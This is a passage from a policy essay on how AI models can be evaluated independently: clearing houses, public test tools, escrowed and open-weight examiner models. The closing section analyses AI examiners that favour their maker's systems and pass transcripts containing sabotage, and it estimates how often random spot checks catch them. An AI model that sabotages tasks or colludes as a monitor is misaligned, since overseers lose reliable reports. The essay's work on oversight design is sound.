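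A state body could fill part of this gap. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators should sometimes receive full, unredacted audit reports. If a regulator also received the underlying transcripts, it could have its own model reread them.

### A clearing house to assign and pay evaluators

Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. On average, each would spend more than twice AISI's annual budget every year. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers.

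Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to put a federal body between developers and their auditors:

1. The clearing house accredits auditors that meet minimum standards, and the government oversees them.
2. Developers that choose to join pay fees into the system.
3. The clearing house, not the developer, assigns an accredited auditor to each audit.
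4. The fees finance the auditors, so no auditor has to win its work from the company it examines.

A critical auditor would then no longer risk losing the client to a more lenient competitor. But because joining is voluntary, a developer that disliked its results could presumably leave and stop paying fees. There are so few frontier developers that one departure could noticeably reduce funding. If six companies contributed equally, it would remove a sixth of the money. A law that made membership compulsory would solve this, but would be much harder to pass.

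The Federation of American Scientists partly bases its case on recent Supreme Court decisions, which it expects to weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies. It therefore wants agencies to oversee private auditors instead of doing all the testing themselves. This is a good argument against relying on a state testing body alone, but the clearing house would be a federal body too. A White House that can restrain CAISI could also press a clearing house to favour particular auditors. Assigning qualified auditors at random would make that harder.

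Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a body funded by the frontier companies, which would test models that they volunteered up to 30 days before release. Jake Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, objected that this would place the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Pooled funding would give any single company less influence over the auditor, but the companies could still share an interest in lenient tests.

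A clearing house could also run one examining model for all its auditors, though this option is not among the published plan's four recommendations. Running ten copies of an open-weight model would cost about $2.1 million a year in computing, or $350,000 for each of six members. Small auditors would get a model that no developer could withdraw, but every audit would share that model's blind spots.

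### Public test tools

Taylor helped set up the US testing centre in 2023 and now runs Axiomatic AI, whose work may give him an interest in better verification. He wants the centre to publish a set of frontier evaluations alongside the government's classified ones. The public set would begin with biological defence, child safety and ways of tracing AI-generated material. Agencies could then require suppliers to show which limits they had checked, how they had checked them and with how much uncertainty. NIST has run a similar validation scheme for cryptographic products since 1995.

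Mathematics is the best example for Taylor's case. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems and produced proofs that a computer could check. Anyone could download and verify them in minutes, without access to the model or an AI to grade the answer. Few safety questions can be checked this way. Nobody has a formal definition of sabotage that a program could apply to a long transcript, so testers still need people or an examining model.

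AISI already provides a testing tool called Inspect, which it released as open-source software in 2024. A tester supplies the tasks, a procedure for the model being tested to follow, and a scoring method, which can be an ordinary program or another AI model. Two institutes that use the same tasks and settings can compare their results more easily. But if a company's model does the scoring, the scoring is not independent, even though the software is open.

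Publishing a test can also help people cheat on it. Taylor answers that the algorithms protecting federal computers are public, and that people trust them for that reason. The comparison is imperfect, because knowing an encryption algorithm doesn't reveal the secret key, whereas a developer that knows the test questions can train a model on them. A public body could get most of the benefit by publishing the method and the scoring software while keeping a fresh set of questions secret. It would need a steady supply of new questions, which an examining model is good at producing.

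### Mixed designs

Named authors have published proposals for private auditing, embedded evaluators, the clearing house and public test tools. The combinations below are logical possibilities, though someone may have published versions of them.

**A rival's model under contract or in escrow.** A testing body could pay a rival of the developer being tested to keep one version of its model available for, say, two years and not to log the prompts. That model would be better at evaluation than any open-weight model, but the testing body might have to go to court if the rival broke the contract. Escrow would give the testing body more protection. The rival would encrypt a copy of the weights, the testing body would store the copy, and a neutral agent would hold the key. If the rival withdrew its service, the agent would release the key and the testing body could run the model itself.

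Escrow would also keep the test questions from the supplier once the body was running its own copy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that evaluation must protect both the developer's system and the evaluator's tests. But escrow requires a company to let a copy of its weights leave its control, and Britain failed to achieve this in 2023. Escrow also might not protect a foreign institute from the US government, since export controls like those of June 2026 could forbid the escrow agent to release the key.

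**Open-weight examiners shared by several states.** Institutes that each adapted a different open model could exchange copies and use them in joint tests. Most of the benefit would come from the first few models. At the average correlation Kohli measured, two examiners are worth 1.4 independent votes, three 1.7 and ten only 2.2. A group of three states would therefore get much of the available variety with far less negotiation than a group of ten.

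**Embedded evaluators could bring their own AI examiner.** An open-weight model contains no secrets, so evaluators could install one on an isolated machine in the developer's offices. They could use it to read transcripts without relying on the developer's AI, and the transcripts would never leave the building. A published fingerprint of the weights would let them verify their copy. The developer would still own the building and choose which records to load, but it would have a weaker security reason to refuse the arrangement.

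A government could borrow a company's model to read every transcript, and use a small model of its own to reread a random sample that the company could not predict. People would settle any disagreements between the two. Suppose there are 100,000 transcripts, the borrowed model has passed 100 that contain sabotage, and the government's model would catch half of any it reread. Rereading 5% of the transcripts would give a 92% chance of catching at least one. If the borrowed model had passed only ten bad transcripts, the chance would be 22%.

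Spot checks by the state model can expose an examiner that regularly favours its maker's systems, but they will often miss a rare failure. If the state model read all 100,000 transcripts with a false-alarm rate of 1%, people would have to check about 1,000 transcripts flagged by mistake, compared with about 50 from a 5% sample. An institute could start with the sample and have its model read everything if the sample revealed a real fault.
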